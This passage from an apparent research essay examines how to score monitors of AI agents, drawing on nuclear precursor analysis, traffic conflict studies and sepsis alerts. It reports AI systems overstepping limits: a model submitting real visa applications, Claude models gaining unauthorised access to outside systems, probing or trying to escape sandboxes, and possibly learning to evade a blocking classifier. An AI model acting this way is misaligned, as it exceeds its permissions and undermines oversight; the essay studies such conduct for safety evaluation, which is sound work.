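A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. There are good reasons to limit what companies must report. Writing a report takes time from the people trying to contain an incident. If a company has to report whatever its risk assessments uncover, it may also do fewer assessments or look less hard.

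Candid reports also create legal risk. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a report of what failed and when engineers knew about it could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps other developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the RAISE Act already gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting. GovAI suggests a trial of safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and honest reports. Such protection can have limits. The FAA's waiver, for example, excludes deliberate violations and accidents.

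The volume of reports could be a problem too. If 100 companies each reported 180 near misses a month, a regulator would receive 18,000 reports a month, well above the usual number at ASRS. If each company reported all 400 of Monitor A's monthly alarms, the regulator would receive 40,000. NASA can handle its reports because experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read them. A state office would need people with comparable knowledge of AI agents, or a serious warning could go unread among thousands of trivial ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) names the triage of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

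These arguments are stronger against immediate, detailed reports than against collecting near misses at all. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers report the most severe incidents quickly and cover many of the others in periodic reports, which they could anonymise and aggregate. That would reduce the burden considerably, but the counts would still not be meaningful if each company used its own definition of a near miss.

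A narrow legal threshold may therefore be reasonable, but it is a bad label for scoring a monitor. Officials deal with many companies, so the law has to limit what they review. A company scoring its own monitor can read a sample of ordinary near misses without sending any of them to the state.

### The October 2026 US guidance

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance that defines control incidents and near-misses without requiring harm. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, which it calls "super intelligence" or SI agents. It defines a control incident as an event in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so breaches the limits or oversight its operator put in place, whether or not the event affects anyone outside the company.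 A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

The Hugging Face breach clearly fits the first definition. A case that Hoefer describes probably fits it too. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and, between May and August, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The department processed none of them, so an alarm on these runs would probably count as false under labels based on harm.

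The federal definitions are closer to a danger label than the state laws are, but they don't match it. An agent that deletes a protected directory has already broken its operator's limits, so the guidance treats a significant deletion as a control incident, even when a backup makes it a near miss for data loss. A control near-miss comes one step earlier, for example when someone shuts down an agent that has looked for a way out of its sandbox and is about to use one.

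The guidance also leaves out some dangerous runs. If an agent runs an approved script that contains a disastrous error, it has done what its operator asked, so the run is not a control incident. The guidance does not treat actions caused by a prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident either, because it considers them instructed. A company that used only these definitions as labels could record a false alarm when a monitor flags a prompt-injected attempt to steal data. Labeling control incidents and dangerous runs separately would be better, because a monitor may detect one well and the other poorly.

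The guidance gives no figure for "reasonably foreseeable". It tells organisations to set clear criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, but lists incident severity scores as future work. Until developers agree on how likely an incident must have been for an event to count as a near miss, their counts may not be comparable. One company may log every failed login, while another logs only escapes that it stopped at the last moment.

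## Grading a near miss by how likely harm was

After a serious event at a US nuclear power plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes its own estimate of the probability of core damage, meaning severe damage to the reactor's fuel from overheating, and compares it with published limits. A company could similarly grade its AI agents' runs by how likely they were to cause harm. A monitor would then earn more credit for catching a run with a 50 percent chance of harm than for catching one with a 5 percent chance.

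### The nuclear precursor programme

In 1978, a review group advised the NRC to use its existing methods for predicting accidents to analyse precursors, which are events that could have developed into an accident. A year later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC then set up the programme described in its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

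Nuclear plant operators must report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Idaho National Laboratory screens 100 to 200 of these reports a year and eliminates about 85 percent. An analyst examines the rest, and a rough calculation is often enough to show that an event was minor. For the others, the analyst sets a computer model of that plant to match the plant's state at the time. The model contains the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that would lead to core damage, with a probability for each. The analyst marks whatever failed during the event as failed, leaves most other equipment at its usual probability of failing, and calculates the probability of core damage. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any event identified as a precursor to core damage.

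If the event disrupted the plant, for example by cutting off its outside power, the result is the probability of core damage given that disruption. If a safety system was broken but nothing disrupted the plant, the result is the increase in the probability of core damage over the time the system was broken, so a faulty pump can be a near miss even if nobody needed it.

An event generally counts as a precursor if the resulting probability is at least one in a million. It is an important precursor at one in 10,000 and a significant precursor at one in 1,000. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for 2024, two with preliminary results. There were 74 in the decade to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. The most recent significant precursor was in 2002, when cracked nozzles, a damaged reactor vessel head and other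 faults at the Davis-Besse plant gave a probability of 6 in 1,000.

These counts can reveal a weakness before it causes an accident. Failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, which equals the highest three-year total in the programme's history.

### The storm at Duane Arnold

On August 10, 2020, a windstorm damaged all six outside power supplies to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators powered its safety systems for about 25 hours. About ten hours after the storm, debris clogged a strainer in the water supply that cooled one of the generators. Operators bypassed the strainer, the generator kept running, and the core was unharmed.

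The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) put the probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000. The analysts treated the loss of power as certain, the strainer as clogged, and a fire pump as out of service for maintenance. They also assumed that outside power could not be restored within 12 hours. They still included the chance of generator failure, even though the generators had worked on the day. In the most likely path to core damage, which made up about 35 percent of the total probability, both generators fail, as do both high-pressure systems that pump water into the reactor.

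The 90 percent range for this estimate runs from 1 to 20 in 10,000. The analysts also published nine alternative calculations with different assumptions. Leaving out the portable pumps and generators that the plant kept for emergencies made the probability about ten times higher. Six of the nine results were above one in 1,000, which would have made the storm a significant precursor. The lowest was still over 300 times the plant's limit for an ordinary precursor. The analysts could therefore be confident that the storm was a near miss, but much less confident about its grade.

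NRC inspectors found no violation at the plant that was more than minor. The operators could be in danger without having broken a rule, just as the agent broke no rule when it ran an approved script with a disastrous error.

### Estimating crashes from close calls

Road engineers measure how close road users came to crashing because they don't have a model of every path to a crash. Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Engineers commonly treat 1.5 seconds or less as critical. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path one second before the car arrives, the post-encroachment time is one second.

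Engineers can then estimate how often the gap would shrink to zero, causing a crash. Songchitruksa and Tarko did this in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, using extreme value theory to estimate the frequency of events more extreme than those in the data. The method needs no crash records and, unlike Heinrich's ratio, doesn't assume a fixed ratio of close calls to crashes.

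In one common version, the analyst keeps only the conflicts with a time to collision below a cut-off of *u* seconds and fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to how far below it they fall. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ. The chance that one of these conflicts is a crash is then

(1 + ξ*u*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

With *u* = 1.5, σ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.20, the chance is about one in 1,000. If ξ is −0.25 instead, it is about one in 65,000. A small error in the shape of the curve can therefore change the predicted number of crashes by a factor of more than 60.

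In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) checked such predictions against police records from five intersections in Leeds. They simulated a morning rush hour at each intersection five times, using a driving model trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic. When they fitted a curve to each simulated hour and averaged the predictions, the results for all five intersections fell within the 95 percent interval around the recorded crash rate. When they pooled the hours and fitted one curve per intersection, only three did. At one intersection, the estimate of ξ ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across the five hours.

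Falling within all five intervals is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the intersections had between one and eight crashes each in three years, which makes the intervals wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have fallen within all five, although choosing that number would have required crash records. It is more encouraging that both versions correctly identified the intersection with the most crashes. Predicting real crashes from the simulated crashes worked very badly. The simulation produced no crashes at some intersections and 47,304 a year at another, probably because the driving model had learned from many close calls but hardly any crashes.

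In *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections*, Anowar, Haque and colleagues (2025) show how far off such estimates can be. They used post-encroachment times to estimate pedestrian crashes at nine intersections in Dhaka, where 36 crashes occurred in five years. Their seven models predicted between 0 and 698 crashes. Two models fitted the close calls almost equally well, but one predicted 41 crashes and the other 566. The model with the worst fit made the second-best prediction, 26. These predictions all include a correction for the small gaps that pedestrians in Dhaka habitually accept; without it, the best model predicted 388,392 crashes.

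An AI company could make a similar mistake if its agents often did things that looked alarming but rarely caused harm. The road studies suggest that close calls are more useful for finding the most dangerous places than for predicting how many accidents will happen there.

### Weighting recall by expected harm

A company can grade a run with two numbers instead of a yes-or-no danger label. The first, *q*, is the probability of a specified harm at the most dangerous point in the run, judged on what could be known then. The second, *s*, is the severity of that harm, measured here in hours of repair work. As in the three-part definition of a near miss, *q* excludes the effect of safeguards that act after the agent does.

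The NRC counts such safeguards because it wants to know how close a plant came to an accident. An AI company may also want that figure to decide whether its backups are good enough, but should not use it to score a monitor.

The product *q* × *s* is the expected harm from a run. Recall weighted by expected harm is

weighted recall = (sum of *q* × *s* over runs with an alarm) / (sum of *q* × *s* over all runs).

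The table shows five invented runs and Monitor C, which assigns each run a probability of harm and raises an alarm at 30 percent or more.

| What the agent did | *q* | *s* (hours) | *q* × *s* | Harm? | C's probability | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the protected directory, which a backup restored | 80% | 50 | 40 | No | 90% | Yes |
| Deleted a customer database without checking whether anyone used it (nobody did) | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | No | 10% | No |
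| Restarted a busy server and interrupted other people's work | 50% | 4 | 2 | Yes | 60% | Yes |
| Replaced a shared spreadsheet with an older copy that turned out to be identical | 10% | 20 | 2 | No | 30% | Yes |
| Deleted temporary files it had created | 1% | 10 | 0.1 | No | 10% | No |

Monitor C caught the only run that did harm, so its recall by outcome is 100 percent. If the company calls a run dangerous when *q* is above 5 percent, four runs are dangerous and C caught three, for a recall of 75 percent. Its weighted recall is 44 divided by 244.1, or 18 percent, because it missed the database run. A monitor that flagged only the database run would have a recall of zero by outcome and 25 percent by the 5 percent threshold, but its weighted recall would be 82 percent.

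Weighted recall estimates the share of expected harm that a monitor flags, which is closer to what a company wants to know than a count of runs. But a monitor that flags everything scores 100 percent, so the company also has to look at how many alarms the monitor raises.

### Scoring a monitor's probabilities

Weighted recall depends only on which runs raised an alarm, so it doesn't measure whether a monitor's stated probabilities are accurate. The company can check that with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores zero.

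Monitor C's squared errors are 0.81, 0.01, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.216. A useless monitor that gave every run a zero probability of harm would score slightly better, at 0.200. Most of C's penalty comes from the deleted directory, to which it gave a 90 percent chance of harm.

With more runs, part of this problem would go away. If harm really occurs with probability *q*, the expected squared error for a run is

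(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term is the same for every monitor, so over many runs the monitor whose probabilities are closest to *q* tends to get the best score, even if most dangerous runs end harmlessly. Outcome labels are less misleading here than for precision, because luck adds noise to the Brier score without favouring monitors that understate the danger.

Backups still distort the scores, however many runs the company collects. If they restore every deleted directory, *y* is always zero for these runs, and a monitor that correctly estimates an 80 percent chance of harm without the backup will always seem far too pessimistic. The company can avoid this by comparing the monitor's probabilities with *q*. The average of (*p* − *q*)² is 0.016 for Monitor C and 0.188 for the monitor that always outputs zero.

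The Brier score doesn't account for severity, so it penalizes C equally for an error of ten percentage points on the directory and on the database, although a mistake about the database matters far more. A company should report the Brier score alongside weighted recall, because C does well on one and badly on the other.

### When an alarm is worth a reviewer's time

An alarm can be worth reviewing even if the run was unlikely to cause harm. Decision-curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006 to evaluate medical predictions, gives a way to work out when. A doctor first decides how likely a disease must be before a biopsy is worthwhile. For a monitor, the equivalent is the lowest probability of harm, *t*, at which an alarm deserves a review. Over *n* runs,

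net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

The fraction *t*/(1 − *t*) converts false alarms into the same units as correct ones. If *t* is 1 percent, the company would accept 99 pointless reviews to find one harmful run. When the only label is a probability, an alarm counts as *q* of a true positive and 1 − *q* of a false positive. Its contribution, before dividing by *n*, is

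*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive whenever *q* is greater than *t*.

*t* depends on how long a review takes and how much time it saves. Suppose a review takes ten minutes and, if the run was on course to do harm, prevents half of the damage. For the spreadsheet, a successful review saves 10 hours, so *t* is ten minutes divided by 10 hours, or 1.7 percent. The run's *q* was 10 percent, so the alarm was worth reviewing even though nothing was lost. For the temporary files, *t* is 3.3 percent and *q* was only 1 percent, so a review would have taken more time than it could be expected to save. For the database, *t* is about one in 3,000.

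The formula also applies to whole monitors. Monitor A, from the earlier comparison, flagged 16 runs that ended in harm and 384 that did not. With *t* at 1 percent, its net benefit is 12 per 100,000 runs, the same as a monitor that found 12 harmful runs and raised no false alarms. Monitor B would score almost 18 at the same threshold. But B raises its alarms after the damage is visible, when a review can prevent less of it, so the company should use a higher *t* for B.

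### No agreed risk model for AI agents

All of this assumes that someone can estimate *q*. The NRC has a model of each plant and long records of how often pumps and generators fail. Even so, its analysts made more than ten changes to the Duane Arnold model. They also relied on placeholder values, which the model's developers had judged reasonable, for the chance that operators would fail to use the portable equipment properly.

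AI companies have no agreed model for estimating how likely a near miss was to cause harm. Failure rates for one agent may not apply to its successor a few months later, and a deleted database has no obvious equivalent of time to collision, a measure used in road safety. A company can sometimes use its own records, such as how often unchecked databases turn out to be in use. It can also re-run the agent from just before the dangerous step and count how often harm results, or ask experts for estimates.

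Rough estimates may be enough. For seven of the ten precursors in 2024, the NRC's official result is a colour band that covers a factor of ten in probability. A company could sort runs into bands too, such as 1 to 10 percent and 10 to 50 percent. If all it knew about the database was that *q* was between 10 and 50 percent, it could still place Monitor C's weighted recall between 8 and 31 percent, which is enough to show that C missed most of the expected harm.

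### Small errors and rare catastrophes

Rough estimates work much less well when the harm is very unlikely and very large. Suppose Monitor C also flags a sixth run, in which an agent had a one in 10,000 chance of causing damage that would take a million hours to repair. The expected harm from this run is 100 hours, and C's weighted recall rises from 18 to 42 percent. If the chance was actually one in 1,000, the expected harm is 1,000 hours and weighted recall is 84 percent. The company would need thousands of similar runs to learn from outcomes alone which probability is right.

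The Brier score has the opposite weakness, because it barely penalizes underestimates of small probabilities. A monitor that put the probability of harm at one in 10,000 when it was really one in 1,000 would add less than a millionth to its squared error for that run. It could underestimate the probability of every potential catastrophe by a factor of ten and still have an excellent Brier score.

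In the nuclear data, a few events dominate the total risk. Two of the 74 precursors in the decade to 2024 account for about 65 percent of the combined risk. One was the storm at Duane Arnold, and the 90 percent range for its probability spans a factor of 20.

A company should therefore report potential catastrophes separately, giving the number the monitor caught and a probability range for each. Otherwise a single doubtful estimate could determine the monitor's overall score. Publishing the results under different assumptions, as the NRC did for Duane Arnold, would let others see which assumptions matter most.

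### Who chooses the threshold

Even with better estimates of *q*, someone must still decide how much danger is too much. The NRC's limit varies between plants. For disruptions, the limit is the probability of core damage after a certain loss of cooling at that plant, if this is above one in a million. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana led to a shutdown with a 6 in a million chance of core damage. The event did not count as a precursor, because Waterford's limit is 18 in a million. At Duane Arnold, where the limit was 1.8 in a million, an event with the same probability would have counted.

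An AI company has to make similar choices. The spreadsheet run counts as dangerous under a limit of 5 percent but safe under a limit of 15 percent. Rating severity also requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide how many hours of lost work are as bad as a leaked medical record.

The company that sets *t* may also have an incentive to set it too high. It pays for the reviewers, while its customers or strangers may suffer much of the harm. If it counts only its own losses, it will conclude that many alarms aren't worth reading when they are.

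The choice of *t* can change whether a monitor appears useful. Monitor A's net benefit is positive when *t* is 1 percent but negative when *t* is 5 percent, and a negative net benefit would mean the company was better off ignoring the monitor's alarms. Vickers and Elkin's method deals with this by plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds. If a company published such a curve, and fixed its own threshold before seeing the results, customers could check whether they would have made the same choice.

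## When the alarm itself prevents the harm

So far, Monitor A has only read runs after they finished. Suppose the company now lets it block actions before they run, and every block works. In a month with 200 dangerous runs, A blocks 160 of them, including 16 that would have caused harm. The 4 harms that still occur all come from runs it missed. If only realized harm counts, none of A's 400 alarms was correct and it caught none of the 4 harms, so its precision and recall are both zero.

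When A could only read, its outcome precision was 4 percent and its outcome recall 80 percent. A faulty block would restore part of that score. If half the blocks failed at random, about 8 of the 16 harms would still occur, giving A a precision of 2 percent and a recall of 8 in 12, or 67 percent. If an engineer then repaired the block, A's scores would fall and the repair would appear to have broken the monitor. Monitor B would keep most of its score because it waits for visible damage, when there is little harm left to prevent.

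### Two outcomes for every run

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. Each run has two: *Y*(0) is 1 if harm occurs when nobody acts on the monitor's output, and *Y*(1) is 1 if harm occurs when someone does. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, write the observed outcome as

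*Y* = *Y*(0) × (1 − *W*) + *Y*(1) × *W*,

where *W* is 1 if the model raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't.

To judge the monitor, the company wants to know *Y*(0), the harm if no one had acted. Precision is the share of alarms with *Y*(0) = 1, and recall is the share of runs with *Y*(0) = 1 that raise an alarm. The log records *Y*(0) for runs without an alarm, but for blocked runs it records only *Y*(1), the harm after someone acted. An investigator might eventually find out whether a phishing email cost someone their savings, but can't observe what a blocked command would have done.

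Four combinations are possible when a monitor blocks an action.

| Harm if nobody acts? | Harm after the block? | Example | By outcome, the alarm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The block saves the only copy of the raw data | False |
| Yes | Yes | The agent finds another command and deletes the data anyway | Correct |
| No | Yes | The block interrupts a database update and corrupts the database | Correct |
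| No | No | The block stops the agent from deleting its own temporary files | False |

Under outcome labels, an alarm that triggers a block therefore counts as correct only if the block failed or caused the harm itself. Something similar to the corrupted database example can happen in medicine. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues warn of "harmful self-fulfilling prophecies", in which a prediction model still looks accurate after deployment although its use harms patients. This could happen if doctors gave up on patients who were predicted to die.

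The company is missing less information than it might seem. It can count the harms in runs without an alarm, so it lacks only *N*, the number of harms that would have occurred without the monitor. Then

recall = 1 − (missed harms / *N*)

precision = (*N* − missed harms) / alarms.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) derives equivalent formulas for medical alerts. When *N* is 20, A's recall is 80 percent and its precision is 4 percent, as before.

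The company could estimate *N* from the months before it turned on blocking, but that assumes nothing else has changed. Ansari and colleagues say this assumption is often untrue in hospitals, and it is probably untrue more often for AI agents. The same 4 misses mean a recall of 90 percent if a new agent would have caused 40 harms, but 60 percent if it would have caused 10.

### How treatment changes an alert's measured accuracy

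Many hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. If a doctor responds to the warning and the patient recovers, the warning looks wrong.

To find out how large this effect could be, Ansari and colleagues took a published model for hospital wards and kept its scores for real patients, but altered the patients' records. If the model had flagged an untreated patient, they changed the record to "treated" with a chosen probability. If that patient had deteriorated, they erased the deterioration with a second chosen probability, as though the treatment had worked. Then they compared the scores with the altered records.

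As both probabilities approached 1, the model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far worse than guessing, and the area under its precision-recall curve fell from 0.36 to 0.00. The model seemed to rank patients backwards because the ones who still deteriorated were mostly those it had scored as low risk. No hospital treats every flagged patient successfully, but software that refuses to run flagged commands can prevent nearly all the harm they would cause.

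The effect can be large even when alerts change treatment only modestly. In a second simulation, with a million patients, alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. Measured recall was off by about 40 percent of its true value and measured precision by about 65 percent. With errors of that size, a true recall of 80 percent would appear as 48 percent, and a true precision of 4 percent as 1.4 percent. The error is larger for precision because a prevented harm drops out of the recall calculation, but its alarm still counts in the denominator of precision.

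One model can also distort another's score. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes research on how deploying a model affects its own later performance and that of other models. A company with several AI monitors should expect the same problem. If one monitor blocks a deletion and another correctly flags the run afterwards, both alarms count as false under outcome labels.

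### Collision warnings that look unnecessary

Airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them how to adjust or maintain their vertical speed. The International Civil Aviation Organization calls such an instruction unnecessary if there "was not or would not have been a risk of collision". The words "would not have been" make the label partly counterfactual.

*Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) examined 36,689 of the collision avoidance system's instructions to pilots in five busy areas of US airspace. In about two thirds of the encounters, the aircraft passed roughly 500 feet apart vertically, and in another 7 percent they passed about 1,000 feet apart. Both are standard spacings, so around three quarters of the instructions may have resulted from normal, safe flying. The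 system reacts to a 500-foot gap because its vertical threshold is at least 600 feet. It also has no information about whether a climbing crew intends to level off.

Radar records the gap between the aircraft after the pilots have received the instruction, so a safe gap does not prove that the instruction was unnecessary. Suppose a crew forgets to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft until a TCAS instruction prompts it to. Its radar track could look just like that of a crew that had always planned to level off.

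This matters little for the 51 percent of instructions in which both aircraft were already flying level, about 500 feet apart, but more for the 22 percent in which at least one aircraft was levelling off and ended up at a standard spacing. Engineers can study such cases by simulating the encounters. Lincoln Laboratory (2018) simulated more than eight million encounters based on recorded tracks.

An AI company can judge whether some alarms were correct from what the agent was doing at the time. If the record shows that the agent was deleting temporary files it had just created, the alarm was false, and the company doesn't need to know how the run would have ended.

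### Running the monitor silently

A company can observe *Y*(0) directly by letting the monitor score runs without blocking anything or telling anyone. Hospitals do this before turning on an alert. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the medical-record software supplier Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For almost six months in 2024, the model scored patients in a group of Massachusetts hospitals every 15 minutes, but their clinicians never saw the scores.

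The test covered 198,494 hospital visits. By the definition most common in research, 2.9 percent of patients had sepsis. At one threshold, the model flagged 82 percent of these cases with a precision of 11 percent, and half of its correct warnings came at least 3.4 hours early. Nobody acted on the warnings, so they could not have biased these figures.

However, doctors were still treating patients they were worried about, so the test measured what happened without the alert rather than without any care. A silent AI monitor also runs alongside other safeguards, such as backups, access controls and users who interrupt the agent, so the company has to say which of these stay in place when it defines *Y*(0).

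With silent running, evaluators still have to decide what counts as harm. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85.

Schuler and colleagues explain that if future patients resemble past ones, a hospital can use such data to predict how many alarms an alert will raise. The number of correct alarms is an upper limit on how many bad outcomes the alert could prevent, because some patients will be beyond help by the time it sounds. Two models can therefore have the same recall while one prevents far more harm.

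The problem is harder if the monitor can intervene several times in one run. When Claude Code's monitor refuses an action, the agent looks for another route, so the rest of the silent record no longer shows what would have happened. A monitor that checks 20 actions can produce about a million (2²⁰) different alarm histories. One solution is to score only the first alarm in each run. Schuler and colleagues note that this gives the right number of alarms if everyone ignores the later ones, and it also suits a monitor that stops the run at its first alarm.

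A silent monitor prevents nothing. In the opening example, running A silently for a month would allow 16 harms that it could have stopped.

### Withholding some interventions at random

A company can reduce that cost by switching off only some interventions, chosen at random. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes a planned trial of this kind. Staff saw the sepsis alerts on some wards, while on others the software recorded the alerts but hid them. The researchers randomised when each ward's alerts became active. The hidden alerts show what happens to flagged patients under ordinary care, and comparing the two groups of wards shows what the alerts achieve.

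The trial took place in five Saudi hospitals. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts. The researchers could justify hiding alerts because they did not know whether the alerts would help. It would be much harder for a hospital to justify hiding them now just to measure their accuracy. Ansari and colleagues object to permanent random withholding because patients without an alert may be at greater risk once it is part of standard care.

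For an AI monitor, the ethical problem is smaller when little is at stake. Suppose 300 of A's 400 monthly alarms concern actions that could waste at most an hour of someone's time, and the company lets a random tenth of them proceed. If 14 of the 360 actions allowed in a year do harm, estimated precision on these alarms is about 4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 2.3 to 6.4 percent. Getting this estimate means allowing 14 minor harms, which the company could make even smaller by copying the affected files before each action, recording any damage and then restoring them.

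With randomisation, the company compares runs from the same period, so it doesn't have to assume that this year's agents resemble last year's. But the result applies only to the kinds of alarm that the company was willing to ignore. A precision of 4 percent on alarms about wasted time is almost no guide to the precision of alarms about attempts to steal passwords. The company also has to judge the stakes correctly before it lets an action through.

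### Weighting the runs that people let through

Many companies let a flagged action proceed if a user or reviewer approves it. These runs show *Y*(0), but they are not a random sample. Inverse-probability weighting, which researchers also use to correct for biased labels, can help if the company knows each run's chance of being let through.

Suppose reviewers look at all 400 of A's alarms. They release half of the 300 that look routine and a tenth of the 100 that look worrying. Of the 150 routine runs they release, 3 do harm, and of the 10 worrying runs, 1 does. The raw harm rate is 4 in 160, or 2.5 percent. With weighting, each released routine run counts as 2 and each released worrying run as 10, so the estimate is 3 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 16 harms in 400 alarms, or 4 percent.

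More than half of that estimate comes from a single run. If that run had ended harmlessly, the estimate would have been 1.5 percent. Weighting also can't estimate the harm from kinds of actions that reviewers never release.

The method also assumes that the company has recorded every reason for releasing a run that bears on whether the run would cause harm. Suppose a reviewer phones the owner of a database, learns that nobody uses it and lets the agent delete it. If the log doesn't mention the call, the company will treat this run as typical of similar-looking deletions, even though the reviewer released it because it was safe, and the estimate will be too low.

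Medical studies have this problem too. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* discusses a study of a sepsis warning system. After statistical adjustment, mortality was 18.7 percent lower among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. The review describes the study as being at serious risk of bias, because staff may respond faster when patients are obviously ill or when shifts are better staffed.

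Ansari and colleagues propose a related correction. They estimate how much the treatment reduces bad outcomes and use this to calculate how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented. In their simulations, the corrected recall and precision closely matched the true values. But the simulated clinicians gave no weight to information that only they could see, so the simulations didn't test the method against hidden reasons like those in the database example. The correction is also harder to apply to AI monitors. Doctors can often learn a drug's effect from other studies, but the effect of a block that always works is the harm the run would have done, which the company doesn't know.

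### Scoring only what came before the intervention

The company can also cut each record off before anyone intervened and measure how well the monitor did up to that point. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) did this for an earlier version of Epic's sepsis model, using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The researchers looked for the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood test. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, such a sign came before the patient met the formal definition.

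| Predictions included | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the definition and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9 percent of all stays, so a precision of 5 percent is about what a hospital would get by flagging patients at random. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from data that reflected doctors' own reactions, so intervention made the model look better than it was, although having less data early in a stay may explain part of the drop. The newer version held up better in a similar check by Dutta and colleagues. Under the research definition, its AUC did not fall when they kept only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when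 they kept only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use to assess sepsis.

An AI monitor that reads finished runs can pick up similar clues, such as a user typing "stop" or a refusal message from another monitor.

Cutting the record just before the first such reaction removes these clues but does not correct the label. If doctors treat a patient early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the warning still counts as false. The company therefore also needs the danger label, which leaves out the monitor's own effect. Under that label, A's precision stays at 40 percent and its recall at 80 percent.

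The danger label assumes that reviewers can estimate the chance of harm. If they believe that half of all blocked deletions would have destroyed something important, when the true share is a tenth, they cannot discover the error from the blocked runs. It is probably best to score every alarm by danger, and to test the reviewers' estimates by letting a small random sample of low-stakes actions proceed despite the alarm.

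### When the harm could be grave

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor for which withholding the block would be indefensible. In July 2026, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models being tested without their usual cyber safeguards had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. By the end of August, it had built a classifier that monitors its internal cyber evaluations in real time. The classifier flags a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. It then blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

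Ending the task at the first alarm keeps the scoring simple, because each task has at most one alarm to score. But it also ends the record, so nobody learns whether the model would have got out or given up at the next step.

Silent running would let such a model continue toward other people's computers to improve a statistic, and random withholding would do the same on a smaller scale. Both are unacceptable on live systems when the possible harm is grave, however useful the data. Weighting adds no danger by itself, but it needs flagged runs that someone let through, and here there should be none. The remaining options are to judge each flagged run by its record up to the block, and to test the model where it can't reach anything real.

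Old transcripts are another safe source of evidence. While its cyber evaluations were paused, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling. It did find that models had exploited configuration errors, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. The new classifier had not interrupted these runs, so Anthropic could score it on them as if it had been running silently, without any new risk. Every alarm would be false if judged by outcome, though some of the runs that exploited a configuration error might well be near misses if judged by danger. The transcripts contain no escapes from the sandbox tooling, so Anthropic can't use them to estimate how many the classifier would catch, and later models may behave differently.

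A block can even change the agent being monitored. Anthropic uses a similar classifier during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and says it modified this version to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. If a block makes the model lose reward, the model might learn to stop trying to escape or to try in ways the classifier doesn't notice, and either change would reduce the number of alarms.

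## Re-running a trajectory to see what would have happened

When a blocked action is too dangerous to allow on live systems, a company can sometimes copy the environment, remove the block and let the agent continue in the copy, where it can't do real damage. If 9 of 30 continuations end in harm, the company can estimate the run's chance of harm at roughly 30 percent.

### The procedure

A re-run takes five steps:

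1. Restore the files, accounts and databases to their state at the alarm, along with everything the agent had read by then.
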